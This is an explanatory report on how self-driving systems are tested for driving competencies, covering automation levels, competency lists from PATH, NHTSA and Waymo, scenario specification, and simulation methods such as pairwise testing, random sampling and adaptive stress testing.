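# Behavioural competency tests for self-driving systems: the lists of driving skills, the simulated tests, and what a pass shows

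## What is tested when a self-driving system is tested

A behavioural competency is a driving skill, such as turning left across oncoming traffic or stopping for a school bus, that a self-driving vehicle must show under stated conditions. Each competency has a measurable criterion for success. Since 2015 researchers, regulators and companies have drawn up lists of these skills and built tests for them, most of which run in simulation. They test an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving without a human watching the road, at least under some conditions.

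Self-driving systems are in daily commercial use. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, served 15 cities at the start of December 2026 and gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024, according to *Waymo开放青少年Robotaxi服务 家庭用户成增长关键* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, according to the state data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Tesla, Amazon's Zoox and Motional compete with Waymo in the United States. Motional removed the safety drivers from its Las Vegas cars only at the beginning of December, according to a Bloomberg story on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's page *Self-driving & robotaxis*. Baidu's Apollo Go was running in more than ten Chinese cities by June and had been running in Dubai since March, according to 吳's *機器人計程車全球競速*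 (2026). Waymo had planned to start in London in September but still had no permit by the middle of that month, according to Popa's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* (2026).

### The levels of automation

People use the word "self-driving" for different products. The usual way to sort them is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineers' association. It has six levels: no automation (Level 0), driver assistance (1), partial automation (2), conditional automation (3), high automation (4) and full automation (5). Up to Level 2 a human is driving, even if the car holds its lane and keeps its distance. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a glossary on the site NewlyPossible.org, explains this in everyday terms by saying that a person who has to pay attention is still driving.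 From Level 3 upwards the system performs the complete driving task while it is on, and the term "automated driving system" covers only these three levels.

Levels 3, 4 and 5 differ in who must respond when the system cannot continue driving. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may look away from the road, for example in a motorway traffic jam, but must take over in good time when the system requests it. SAE calls this person the "fallback-ready user" in the table of roles reprinted in *Level of Driving Automation*. At Level 4, nobody in the car has to take over. If the system cannot continue, it must stop the vehicle itself, which is why a robotaxi can travel with an empty front seat. A Level 5 system would do the same wherever and whenever a competent human could drive. Tesla is one company with this goal, according to 吳.

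A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car may run at Level 2 on a city street and at Level 3 in a motorway traffic jam. The level also records the roles that the designers intended for the driver and the system, whatever happens in practice. SAE International still considers a person who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control to be the driver. A level does not measure how well a system drives. A Level 4 system can drive badly and remain at Level 4, so its driving has to be assessed by other means.

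### The driving task and its limits

California, where most of the early robotaxi testing took place, legally defines the job that a self-driving system takes over. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), calls this job the dynamic driving task and defines it as all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. The task includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It excludes strategic choices about the destination and stops, such as a parent's decision to go to the supermarket by way of the school.

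Engineers have traditionally built the system as a chain of components. For example, an automated car might be following a cyclist who is approaching a van stopped half in the lane. Cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data. Perception software turns the data into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead moving at 4 metres per second. Planning software predicts that the cyclist will swing out around the van, and selects a path and speed that leave room. Control software converts the plan into steering angle and brake pressure. An error in one component affects those after it, so if the perception software misses the cyclist, the car will drive on even if the planning software is perfect. Delays also carry through, and a car at 30 miles per hour covers nearly 7 metres in half a second. Some newer systems merge several of the components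 into one "end-to-end" neural network, which turns sensor data into a path for the car.

A competency test examines where the vehicle went and whether it hit anything. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, call what such a test assesses "behavioural safety". They distinguish it from crashworthiness (how well the car protects people in a collision) and functional safety (whether hardware and software work as they should). In their example, a human driver cuts in sharply. The automated car may detect the manoeuvre accurately, with every component working, and then brake so hard that the car behind runs into it. Or it may have helped cause the cut-in by staying too long in the other driver's blind spot, again without any malfunction.

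Liu and colleagues treat the system as a black box, so an outside tester can examine any company's product without access to its code. But the tester cannot tell from a failed run which part of the system was at fault.

No present self-driving system has to handle every driving condition. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, including types of road, speeds, weather and hours of the day. The ODD limits what the system is tested on. A system whose ODD excludes snow need not show that it can drive in snow, but it does have to detect that snow has started to fall and respond sensibly.

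Often the sensible response is to stop. The California DMV defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A driver with a flat tyre reaches one by pulling onto the hard shoulder and switching on the hazard lights. Some risk can remain, since other people may still run into a car that has stopped in the middle lane of a tunnel. The driving needed to reach a stop can also go wrong. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It came to a halt, then tried to pull over with her underneath. Liu and colleagues report that it dragged her about 20 feet.

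Driverless vehicles can also get help from people elsewhere. For example, a robotaxi may stop at roadworks where a worker is waving traffic onto the wrong side of the cones. It sends its camera images to a person in an office, who confirms that the route past the cones is open, and the car then drives it. In this kind of help, called remote assistance, the person gives information, advice or a new goal, and the system still steers and brakes. The DMV has a separate category, the remote driver, for someone who steers or brakes in real time. Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders that staff remotely drive its Cybercabs, taxis with no steering wheel or pedals, when they get stuck, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a CNBC report. Both kinds of help make results harder to interpret, because a fleet's record on the road includes the work of these people, whereas a simulated test may involve the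 software alone.

### The comparison with a human driving test

Most countries let people drive after a very short examination. The candidate answers questions about the rules, reads a number plate or an eye chart, and then drives for less than an hour, usually much less, while an examiner gives directions and notes faults. She makes some turns, joins a faster road, and parks. The examiner does not check whether she can tell a child from a fire hydrant, or whether she knows that a cyclist who disappears behind a bus is still there and that a police officer's raised hand overrides a green light. She probably won't encounter rare hazards, such as a fallen tree or a loose horse, during the test.

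The test can be short because the examiner assumes all this. Anyone who has lived among people and things for at least sixteen years has these abilities, and someone who can turn left at one junction can almost certainly do it at the next. The examiner only has to test what is new to the candidate, which is handling a car and applying the rules. The assumption is imperfect, and newly licensed drivers do crash more often than experienced ones, but it is based on long experience with people.

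A self-driving system that makes a faultless left turn at noon may fail at the same junction when the sun is low behind the oncoming cars. A tester cannot rule this out on the grounds that any human driver would manage the turn. Liu and colleagues add that failures of learned software are hard to predict and may occur in routine driving as well as in rare situations. They cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand.

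That figure should be read with care because most driving is routine. If 99% of miles were ordinary and the other 1% were ten times as dangerous per mile, ordinary miles would still account for about 91% of crashes. The finding therefore isn't evidence that routine driving is especially hard for software, but it does show that a tester who took ordinary skills for granted, as the human examiner takes much for granted, would skip the conditions in which most crashes occur.

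Liu and colleagues propose a competency test modelled on the driving licence test. It covers basic skills, such as following another car or coping with one that cuts in, but tests each one in many cases, from harmless to dangerous.

### Three places to test, and one claim

Testers use simulation, closed tracks and public roads. In simulation, the software drives a virtual car through a computer model of a road. This allows huge numbers of runs and endangers nobody, but the results can be no more accurate than the model. On a closed track, a real vehicle drives among dummies and staged traffic, so the physics is real, but each run takes time to set up. Public roads supply real traffic, but testers can't control what happens there or stage dangerous events, such as a child running into the street. *An Approach for the Selection and Description of Elements* (Rao, Deosthale and colleagues, 2021),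 a report for the US road safety agency NHTSA, places simulation both before track and road testing and alongside them.

On the road, testing gradually becomes ordinary service. California issues separate permits for testing with and without a driver in the seat, and members of the public may ride in a test vehicle only if they pay nothing. In Tampa, Florida, Waymo at first restricted its driverless cars to its employees, as Quartz (2026) reported in July. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company began admitting members of the public in early September, and that tens of thousands had signed up across Tampa and two other cities. Anyone with the app has been able to hail a ride in Tampa since 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

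Competency testing rests on the claim that testers can split driving into skills, test each skill in many variants, and combine the results into a judgement of safety. A variant is one exact version of a situation, for instance a left turn in drizzle with an oncoming car 60 metres away at 43 kilometres per hour. A company may then present the judgement to a regulator as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. Testers could instead drive the system until the statistics are convincing, but safety-critical events are so rare that this would take billions of miles, according to Liu and colleagues.

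Each part of the claim can be wrong on its own. The list may be missing a skill. The difficulty may also come from combinations of skills, such as a left turn in heavy rain with an unlit cyclist on the crossing, and thirty skills make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Even a large number of variants may miss the speed or angle at which the system fails.

Liu and colleagues write the crash rate of a system as P(A) = E[P(A | x)], which is the probability of a crash A in a driving situation x, averaged over all situations in the proportions in which they occur in real traffic. One run of a competency test shows whether the system crashed in a single situation that the tester picked. It doesn't show how often that situation occurs on the road. Suppose two systems each pass 990 of 1,000 variants, a pass rate of 99%. One fails ten variants with hail, in a city that hardly ever has any, and the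 other fails ten in which a child steps out between parked cars. To judge which is safer, the tester has to know how often the fleet will meet each situation and how badly people would be hurt if the system failed in it.

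## Writing the list of competencies

Before a tester can build a scenario, somebody has to list the skills the system needs. Many American lists descend from one that researchers at the University of California drew up while the state was writing its first rules for self-driving cars. The legislature passed SB 1298, the law behind those rules, in September 2012 and wanted the rules by January 2015. In *Answering the Challenges of Regulating Automated Vehicle Testing and Development in California*, Nowakowski and Shladover explain that the rules were hard to write because the Department of Motor Vehicles had no history of working on technology-intensive issues. It had a little over two years to regulate some of the most complicated systems in the world, in a field that had long been a federal responsibility.

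### The first lists

Nowakowski and Shladover worked at California PATH (Partners for Advanced Transportation Technology), a research programme at Berkeley. In 2015, they and two colleagues, Chan and Tan, published 24 requirements for what a system must be able to do in the traffic it will regularly meet, such as cope with a stopped vehicle. They called these capabilities "necessary, but by no means sufficient" for public operation.

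In *Express Terms* (2015), a draft of its regulations, the California DMV first defined behavioural competency much more broadly, as the ability to operate in all the driving situations a vehicle may encounter on public roads. No finite set of tests could show that a system has this ability. The draft also let a system meet the requirement by making the human operator take over, which works at Level 3 but not in a robotaxi.

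In September 2016 the US Department of Transportation and NHTSA issued the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*. It narrowed the definition to the traffic conditions that a vehicle "will regularly encounter", and included staying in the lane, obeying the law and following reasonable etiquette. It gave 28 example competencies, adapted from PATH's. These included merging at high speed, following a police officer's directions instead of a traffic light, and responding to citizens who direct traffic after a crash.

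The policy was guidance, so companies didn't have to pass any tests. But NHTSA asked them to consider every known competency and to document detailed reasons for any they thought inapplicable. A shuttle operator, for example, could leave out motorway merging by documenting that its route has no motorway. The 28 competencies covered only normal driving. NHTSA wanted separate tests of crash avoidance and of falling back to a minimal risk condition.

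Waymo (2017), the company's first safety report, adopted the 28 competencies and added 19 more, for a total of 47. The additions include school buses, railroad crossings, animals, motorcyclists, faded lane markings and vehicle doors left ajar. Waymo called the 19 "examples", so its internal list may well be longer. Waymo (2020) printed the same additions with one word changed, and repeated that the set of competencies grows or shrinks with the operational design domain.

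Later writers often credit PATH with the 28 competencies on the federal list, which is why PATH's list is reported as having either 24 or 28 items. Rao and colleagues give both numbers. They describe PATH's list as 24 requirements and, a page later, say that Waymo expanded PATH's list of 28.

Their report also contains a table of 47 competencies, which they describe as PATH's and Waymo's combined. The table differs from Waymo's own list, which coincidentally also has 47 entries. The first 24 entries in the table appear to be PATH's originals, since they include items missing from Waymo's list, such as "detect operating envelope". Another 8 match federal entries that PATH's wording did not cover, and 15 match Waymo's additions. The combined table has no entry for one of Waymo's additions, reaching a minimal risk condition when the car cannot leave the travel lane. The nearest entry, "move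 out of travel lane and park", describes the easier case in which the car can leave the lane.

The 47 entries in the combined table fall into six groups:

| Kind of competency | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvres and road layouts | 10 | High-speed merge; car following; roundabouts; railroad crossings; reversing |
| Other vehicles | 9 | Encroaching oncoming vehicle; emergency vehicles; motorcyclists; school buses |
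| People, animals and obstacles | 8 | Yielding at crosswalks; pedestrians elsewhere in the road; distance from cyclists |
| Permanent rules, signs and markings | 7 | Traffic signals; speed limit changes; right of way; faded markings |
| Temporary arrangements and people directing traffic | 7 | Work zones; detours; police officers; citizens after a crash |
| The system's own limits and faults | 6 | Sensor failure; loss of grip; weather beyond the vehicle's capability |

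### From a phrase to something testable

Two testers who start from the heading "Navigate roundabouts" could write very different tests. One might send the car round an empty roundabout at noon, and the other might fill it with cyclists in the rain. In November 2021 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, set out a method to address this problem. In SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Evaluation of Behavioral Competencies* (2021), numbered AVSC00008202111, developers break the driving task down into general behaviours, map those onto an elemental set of competencies, and derive a metric for each. The document notes that a system often uses several behaviours at once. It presents competencies as only a "directional indication" of safety performance and a starting point for further assessment.

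Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, build on the AVSC definition. All three work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. They separate three terms that people tend to use loosely:

- A manoeuvre is a physical control action with no purpose attached, such as braking or steering left.
- A behaviour has a goal, such as changing lanes to avoid an obstacle.
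- A competency adds the conditions and a measure of success. Their example is a lane change in rain at 105 kilometres per hour with a target gap of 2 seconds, scored against SAE's J3237 driving metrics.

By this standard, the 47 entries are behaviours, and each becomes a competency only once the tester supplies the conditions and the criterion.

Shinde and colleagues list 21 behaviours in three settings. Eight are for highway driving, including lane keeping, emergency braking and responding to a vehicle that cuts in. Another eight are for urban driving, including stopping at signals, avoiding people at crosswalks and handling intersections. The other five are for the freight hub, where a truck queues, approaches a loading bay and docks.

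Researchers have done little work on the hub. A truck there must follow the facility's rules as well as traffic law, go to the bay assigned in a digital message, and drive near ground crew on foot. As the truck nears the bay, the system must switch from normal driving to its fallback mode, and Shinde and colleagues know of no published benchmark for that switch.

Every behaviour gets the same template: what triggers it, when it begins and ends, what the system must detect, which metrics apply, and how the requirements shift with conditions. They also mark whether a behaviour mainly involves speed control, steering or both. Here is their specification for an unprotected left turn, meaning one across oncoming traffic without a green arrow, put into plainer words:

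| Field | Unprotected left turn |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The route requires a left turn at a junction with no separate left-turn phase |
| Entry | The signal permits the movement, the system has accepted a gap in oncoming traffic, and nobody is in the crosswalk it would cut across |
| Exit | The vehicle is centred in its new lane and clear of the junction and crosswalk |
| Speed control | Time to collision with the oncoming vehicle is at least τ; the vehicle slows to the yield point and clears the junction in time |
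| Steering | The arc respects the minimum radius and lane boundaries, keeps out of the crosswalk and ends in the right lateral position |
| Detection | Time to collision with oncoming vehicles; people in the near and far crosswalks and their speed; signal phase and countdown; right of way against opposing left-turners |
| Metrics | Too small a margin to oncoming traffic; breach of traffic law; crash; slow response to a hazard |
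| Sensitivity | τ rises in poor visibility; more pedestrians mean longer waits at the crosswalk; with no signal, the vehicle must negotiate by social norms alone |

Time to collision is the time two road users have before they hit each other if neither changes speed or course. The specification gives the threshold as τ, without a value, and a tester needs that value to judge whether the system should turn or wait. Suppose an oncoming car is 60 metres away and travelling at 43 kilometres per hour, so it will arrive in about 5 seconds. If τ is 4.5 seconds, the system may turn. In a lane-change example, Shinde and colleagues raise the threshold by an illustrative 20% for rain at night. The same increase here would raise τ to 5.4 seconds, and the system would have to wait.

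The specification has other gaps. Its exit condition describes only a completed turn, so it does not cover a car that has rolled forward into the junction when the light goes red. The specification includes poor visibility from weather and darkness but not a view blocked by another vehicle. According to Let's Talk Self-Driving's *Handling the Everyday Tasks of Driving*, Waymo's engineers do test this by placing a large truck in the line of sight, and they also make left turns harder by adding lanes of oncoming traffic or shortening the green light. The template is still useful, because a missing case is much easier to spot in a form with eight fields than in the phrase "perform turns". Shinde and colleagues call the taxonomy illustrative and incomplete.

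### Four places to look for entries

Experts wrote PATH's list by thinking about what driving involves. A tester can build a more systematic list from the operating conditions, crash records, the law or problems that have already occurred. For example, a company might plan to run a driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital, in daylight, on streets with a 25 mph limit.

**Operating conditions.** The company begins with the shuttle's ODD and works out what the vehicle will have to do about each element in it. *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018) provides a starting checklist. As Rao and colleagues summarise it, the framework sorts conditions into physical infrastructure, operational constraints, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones. A level crossing by the station adds one competency to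 the list, and a school zone adds several. Because of the hospital, the shuttle will meet far more ambulances than most vehicles do. The speed limit rules out high-speed merging. The shuttle also needs to recognise dusk, because its ODD ends then.

Shinde and colleagues write this method as a formula, S(b, ω) = b ⊗ ω, where b is a behaviour, ω is one full description of the conditions, and S is the resulting family of test scenarios. The description has six layers, taken from the German PEGASUS project: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environment, and digital information. With only three settings for each layer, there would be 3⁶ = 729 descriptions, and 21 behaviours would give 15,309 families. The formula covers conditions thoroughly, but only for the behaviours it is given, so it won't produce a test of reversing if nobody has thought to include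 reversing.

NHTSA sorts American crashes by what the vehicles were doing just before impact. Its current typology, based on crashes from 2011 to 2015, has 36 pre-crash scenarios and assigns each crash to one of them. Rao and colleagues report that 27 of the 36 form nine groups, such as rear-end, lane change and crossing paths. Among crashes in which a car or other light vehicle made the critical move, these nine groups cover 94% of fatal crashes and 89% of police-reported ones. The most common scenario is running into a stopped vehicle, with about 1,050,000 crashes a year, or 18.6% of the total.

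Crash records tie the list to real harm, but a tester has to weigh severity as well as frequency. In these figures, crashes with animals are more than four times as common as crashes with pedestrians (about 298,000 a year against 69,000), but that doesn't make avoiding animals four times as important as avoiding people. The larger problem is that all these crashes happened to human drivers. Rao and colleagues say that automated vehicles may have a different mix of crash types, and that testing competencies might reveal types that are rare in the human record.

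Some crash types are also awkward to test. Rao and colleagues left out scenarios in which a vehicle loses control or runs off the road, because a tester would have to force the vehicle into a skid. They argue that telling an automated system what to do tests only whether it follows commands. They would instead watch for skids and road departures that arise in other tests, for example when the vehicle comes upon a stopped car on a wet bend.

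A company can draw competencies from traffic law by going through the vehicle code and writing an entry for each duty. The pass criterion then takes little work to write, such as whether the vehicle stopped at the stop sign. Older lists did very little of this. The federal list of 28 competencies has one entry, "Follow Local and State Driving Laws", for what may be hundreds of separate rules. Shinde and colleagues list speed limits, speed zones, signals, stop signs and right of way separately.

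The law leaves out a good deal of driving, however. A vehicle can obey every rule and still be so hesitant or abrupt that other drivers cannot predict what it will do. Shinde and colleagues count courtesy and predictability as part of compliance but concede that these are harder to specify than legal duties. In *Being good (at driving)*, Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have tried to define good driving for over a century, and they propose a concept called "Drivership" to bring the many existing principles and models together. A tester who lists "follows reasonable etiquette" as a competency therefore has to decide what good driving is, which is still disputed.

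Incidents supply entries that nobody would have thought of at a desk. The Cruise robotaxi, for example, dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over. The 47-entry table lists pulling over as a skill ("move out of travel lane and park"), but no entry requires the system to check first that nobody is under the car. Waymo drew some of its test scenarios from hazards its cars had met in eight years of driving, alongside the federal typology and the national database of fatal crashes. The weakness of this method is that somebody usually has to get hurt, or nearly hurt, before the list improves. Listing a skill also doesn't guarantee that the system has it. Waymo listed school buses in 2017, and its robotaxis later drove past stopped ones.

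The shuttle company would do best to use all four sources, since each omits things that another includes. Comparing lists with different origins is also an easy way to find omissions. For instance, although NHTSA put staying in the lane first in its own definition of competency, none of the 47 entries in either version is simply to do that, perhaps because it seemed too obvious. Waymo tests lane keeping in a separate set of tests built from crash types, among which running off the edge of the road accounted for 19% of the vehicles involved. Lane keeping is also one of the 21 behaviours that Shinde and colleagues list. However, their taxonomy has no entry for school buses, roundabouts or railroad crossings, and it includes work zones only as a condition under which the truck performs another behaviour.

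### Checking the list against the tests

A complete list is of little use if the tests exercise only part of it. Rao and colleagues compared the two. They picked five common types of scenario and recorded which of the 47 competencies each would call on:

| Scenario type | Share of crashes, 2011–2015 | Competencies exercised |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 31% | 4 |
| Vehicle ahead changes lanes | 12% | 3 |
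| Pedestrian, cyclist or animal | 7% | 8 |
| Crossing paths at a junction | 20% | 4 |
| Merging | No matching crash type | 6 |

The last column has 25 entries but only 20 different competencies, because five appear under two types. Rao and colleagues classed another 12 as general, meaning they could arise in any scenario. They did not cover the other 15, which included school buses, railroad crossings, roundabouts, motorcyclists, parking lots, reversing and an oncoming vehicle that strays into the lane. The 15 also included all seven entries on temporary arrangements, such as work zones, detours and police officers directing traffic.

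The four crash-based types account for about 71% of crashes, yet a test programme built on all five types would miss nearly a third of the competencies on the list. The most likely reason is that human drivers seldom crash because they misread, for example, a flagger's sign, so crash records contain little evidence of such skills. These skills may still be hard for software. Merging has no crash type of its own either, and Rao and colleagues added it as the fifth type only because several competencies required it.

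The shortfall may be larger. The 12 general competencies include responding to emergency vehicles, sensor faults and unexpected darkness. A rear-end test includes an ambulance only if the tester adds one. Without such additions, 27 of the 47 competencies go untested. The crash shares also overstate what the tests cover. Junction crashes make up 20% of the total, but the left turns across traffic that Rao and colleagues worked out account for only 9.2%.

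Rao and colleagues wanted their five scenarios to be varied examples for working out how to describe a scenario precisely. They said the five were neither necessary nor sufficient for assessing safety, so none of this makes them a failed safety test. Other testers can borrow the method of checking, which needs only a table with competencies down one side and tests along the top. Any row without a mark is a competency that no test covers.

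### How finely to divide driving

PATH's list had 24 entries, the federal government's had 28 and Waymo's had 47, while Shinde and colleagues' has 21. Much of the difference comes from wording. The combined table separates "detect emergency vehicles" from "respond to emergency vehicles", while the federal list puts both in one entry. The separation helps an engineer with access to the software, because failing to detect an ambulance requires a different repair from failing to respond to one that was detected. The single entry is better for an outside tester who can observe only the car's movements and usually cannot tell the two failures apart.

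How driving skills are divided into entries also affects any score. Five of the 47 entries in the combined table mention pedestrians, compared with two of the 28 in the federal list. A system that failed every pedestrian entry and passed all the others would score 89% on the combined table and 93% on the federal list. Neither figure describes the system well, so testers should be suspicious of any result in the form "passed 45 of 47".

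An entry is too broad if no single criterion can determine whether the system passed. "Follow local and state driving laws" is too broad, and so is "navigate intersections and perform turns", because a right turn on an empty road and a left turn across three lanes have different triggers and dangers. An entry for left turns in drizzle behind a parked van is too narrow, because it differs from other left turns only in its conditions, which the tester can vary within one competency. The template of Shinde and colleagues gives a workable rule. Two situations need separate entries if their triggers, exits or detection requirements differ, but not if only the sensitivity field does.

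Even a well-divided list leaves out the transitions between behaviours. A truck that leaves the highway for a city street has to switch from highway to city driving at some point on the ramp, and Shinde and colleagues found no published specification for this kind of change. They also found no public metric for how much of a behavioural specification a set of tests covers. They propose to develop one, and suggest labelling each segment of a working fleet's driving logs with the behaviour and conditions it contains. A company could then count how often its vehicles had performed each behaviour, and in what weather or traffic. Segments that fit none of the labels would be the most valuable, because they would contain driving that is missing from the list.

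## Turning one competency into many test variants

Making an unprotected left turn is one competency, but a car may have to do it in front of a distant van on an otherwise empty road, or between two fast cars in the rain. A simulator can run only exact situations, with a position and a speed for every road user. The tester therefore has to break the competency down into exact situations and choose which to run.

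### From words to exact values

Testers usually work through three levels of detail, which Rao and colleagues define. A functional scenario describes the situation in plain language, such as "the tested car turns left at traffic lights, across oncoming traffic, without a green arrow". A logical scenario adds parameters, such as the oncoming car's speed, and gives each one a range. A concrete scenario gives every parameter an exact value, so that anyone can repeat the test. The concrete scenarios made from one logical scenario are its variants.

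Here is a logical scenario for the left turn, with illustrative numbers. Distances and times count from the moment the tested car reaches the point where it must yield.

| Parameter | Range | Five values to test | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the oncoming car | 30–70 km/h | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 50 km/h |
| Distance of the oncoming car | 20–100 m | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 m |
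| Second oncoming car | Absent, or up to 3 s behind | None; 1 s or 3 s behind in the same lane; 1 s or 3 s behind in the next lane | 1 s behind in the next lane |
| Share of the oncoming lanes that a stopped truck hides | 0–100% | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 50% |
| Green time left | 3–25 s | 3, 6, 10, 15, 25 | 6 s |
| Rain | 0–20 mm per hour | 0, 1, 4, 10, 20 | 1 mm per hour |
| Light | Noon to unlit night | Noon, low sun, dusk, lit street at night, unlit street at night | Dusk |
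| Pedestrian stepping onto the crosswalk | After 0–6 s, or never | 0, 2, 4, 6, never | Never |

In this concrete scenario, the first oncoming car arrives after 4.3 seconds, the second arrives after 5.3 seconds, and the light changes after 6 seconds. If the system has to keep a margin of 4.5 seconds, it must let both cars pass, which leaves 0.7 seconds of green. The truck may also hide the second car until late. None of the eight values is extreme, so the difficulty comes from the combination.

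The second oncoming lane, the truck and the short green light come from Waymo's left-turn tests. According to Let's Talk Self-Driving, Waymo's engineers stage dozens of real left turns and then create hundreds of simulated variations of each. Even two dozen staged turns with 200 variations each would make 4,800 variants of this competency. The truck adds parameters, such as its length, height and position, that don't apply when there is no truck, so a tester may find it simpler to write one logical scenario with the truck and another without it.

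Rao and colleagues work through a left turn in which the tested car goes straight and an oncoming vehicle turns across its path. They vary the other vehicle's speed from 5 to 55 mph and the road's friction coefficient from 0.1 to 1. They also vary the other vehicle's length, because a bus takes longer than a car to clear the junction. By contrast, NHTSA's draft track test for the same encounter has only three combinations of speeds, with no speed above 25 mph.

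A tester can't set every parameter directly. The system under test chooses its own speed, so Rao and colleagues propose giving it only a starting point and a destination, and making the other road users act when it reaches a certain position or distance. The system may never reach that trigger. In their example, a car in front is due to brake once the tested car comes within 20 metres, but the tested car keeps a longer gap, so the braking never happens. A left-turn test could go wrong in the same way if the oncoming car is due to set off when the tested car reaches the yield point, and a cautious system stops two metres short of it. The run would end without a crash because the oncoming car never moved. Rao and colleagues want software to check after each run that the intended encounter took place, since a tester could otherwise count runs without it as passes.

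### Counting the variants

Eight parameters with five values each give 5⁸ = 390,625 variants. If each run takes 20 seconds, one computer would need 90 days to run them all, and 1,000 computers would need a little over two hours. A large company could therefore run every variant of this left turn. With twelve parameters, though, there would be 244 million variants, which would take the 1,000 computers eight weeks, and the company would have to repeat the runs whenever it changed the software.

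The advantage of a grid is that it shows the pattern of failures, for instance that they all occur in heavy rain with the oncoming car less than 50 metres away. It does not show what happens between the tested values. An oncoming car 60 metres away arrives in 5.4 seconds at 40 km/h and in 4.3 seconds at 50 km/h. A system that needs 4.5 seconds would switch from going to waiting at 48 km/h. This grid has no variant near that speed, where the system might start to turn and then abort the turn. Rao and colleagues suggest smaller steps wherever the results become interesting.

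A tester also should not quote the pass rate from a grid as a measure of safety. Suppose a system fails every variant at 20 metres and passes all the others, so its failure rate is 20%. If the tester adds five more distances beyond 100 metres, the failure rate drops to 10%, even though the system drives the same way.

Pairwise testing, a method from software engineering, needs far fewer variants. It relies on the observation that many faults appear when only one or two parameters take particular values. The tester picks a set of variants in which every value of each parameter occurs at least once with every value of every other parameter. With five values per parameter, any two parameters have 5 × 5 = 25 combinations, and each variant can contain only one of them, so the set needs at least 25 variants. That minimum is enough for up to six parameters, but eight parameters require more, in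 practice a few dozen, which is still few enough to run on a test track.

The smaller set leaves out most combinations of three or more values. Any three of the parameters have 125 combinations of values, so 40 variants can include at most 32% of them. If the system fails only when the truck hides half the oncoming lanes, a second car follows in the next lane and the light is about to change, the set will probably miss the failure. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 125 variants.

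Pairwise testing can also miss a failure that needs only two values. For example, the only variant with both heavy rain and a fully blocked view might have an oncoming car 100 metres away at 30 km/h. That car is 12 seconds away, so the system can turn safely without having seen it. The pair counts as covered, although neither the rain nor the blocked view made any difference. Passing a pairwise set shows that the system can handle those few dozen variants, but it doesn't give a crash rate.

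### Drawing on traffic and searching for failures

A tester who has recordings of real left turns can draw variants from them at random. Ordinary turns then appear as often as they do in traffic, so the tester can estimate how often the system crashes per turn. For example, 3,000 independent draws without a crash would put the rate below about 1 in 1,000 turns, with 95% confidence. This holds only for roads and hours like those in the recordings, and only if the simulated road users behave realistically. The tester should also draw whole turns, because drawing speeds and distances separately would produce combinations that real drivers never create.

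Random draws find rare dangers slowly. If an oncoming driver runs the red light in one turn out of 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of including at least one such driver.

Altering a recorded encounter produces dangerous variants more quickly. Suppose a car turned left two seconds ahead of an oncoming van. The tester can rerun the encounter with the van 10 metres closer or 10 km/h faster and see whether the system still turns. This is a good way to find out how close a real event came to a crash, or whether new software has fixed a known problem. But nobody knows how the van's driver would have reacted in the altered version, and she might well have braked. A simulated crash is evidence that the system chose a bad moment to turn, but it doesn't show that a real crash would have followed. The tester also can't tell from 300 variations of this encounter how often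 such encounters happen.

Other methods use the result of each run to choose the next. In adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance software, an algorithm controls the disturbances in a run, such as the oncoming car's acceleration and the errors in the sensor data. The algorithm gets a reward when the run ends in a crash and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance. Over many runs it moves towards the most probable sequence of disturbances that leads to a crash. Without the penalty, it would mostly return crashes that no system could be blamed for, such as one in which the oncoming driver aims at the tested car.

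Testers can also use adversarial agents, which are simulated road users programmed to provoke a crash. Liu and colleagues pick one at each dangerous moment of a simulation. For every nearby vehicle, they multiply the probability that a human driver would make each possible move by the probability that the move would cause a crash, then add up the products. The vehicle with the highest total becomes much more likely to make its dangerous moves, while the others drive normally. Suppose an oncoming driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of speeding up at a yellow light, which would cause a crash half the time, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of swerving into the tested car, which would always cause one. The products are 0.0005 and 0.000001, so the simulated driver would speed up far more often than swerve.

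A search of this kind can expose failures that nobody thought to look for, but the number of crashes it finds is a poor measure of safety on the road. A longer search will usually find more crashes, and fifty crashes may have a single cause. If the search finds none, the tester knows only that this algorithm found no crashes in the time allowed. To get a crash rate, the tester must correct for how much more often dangerous moves occur in the simulation than in traffic, a calculation called importance sampling.

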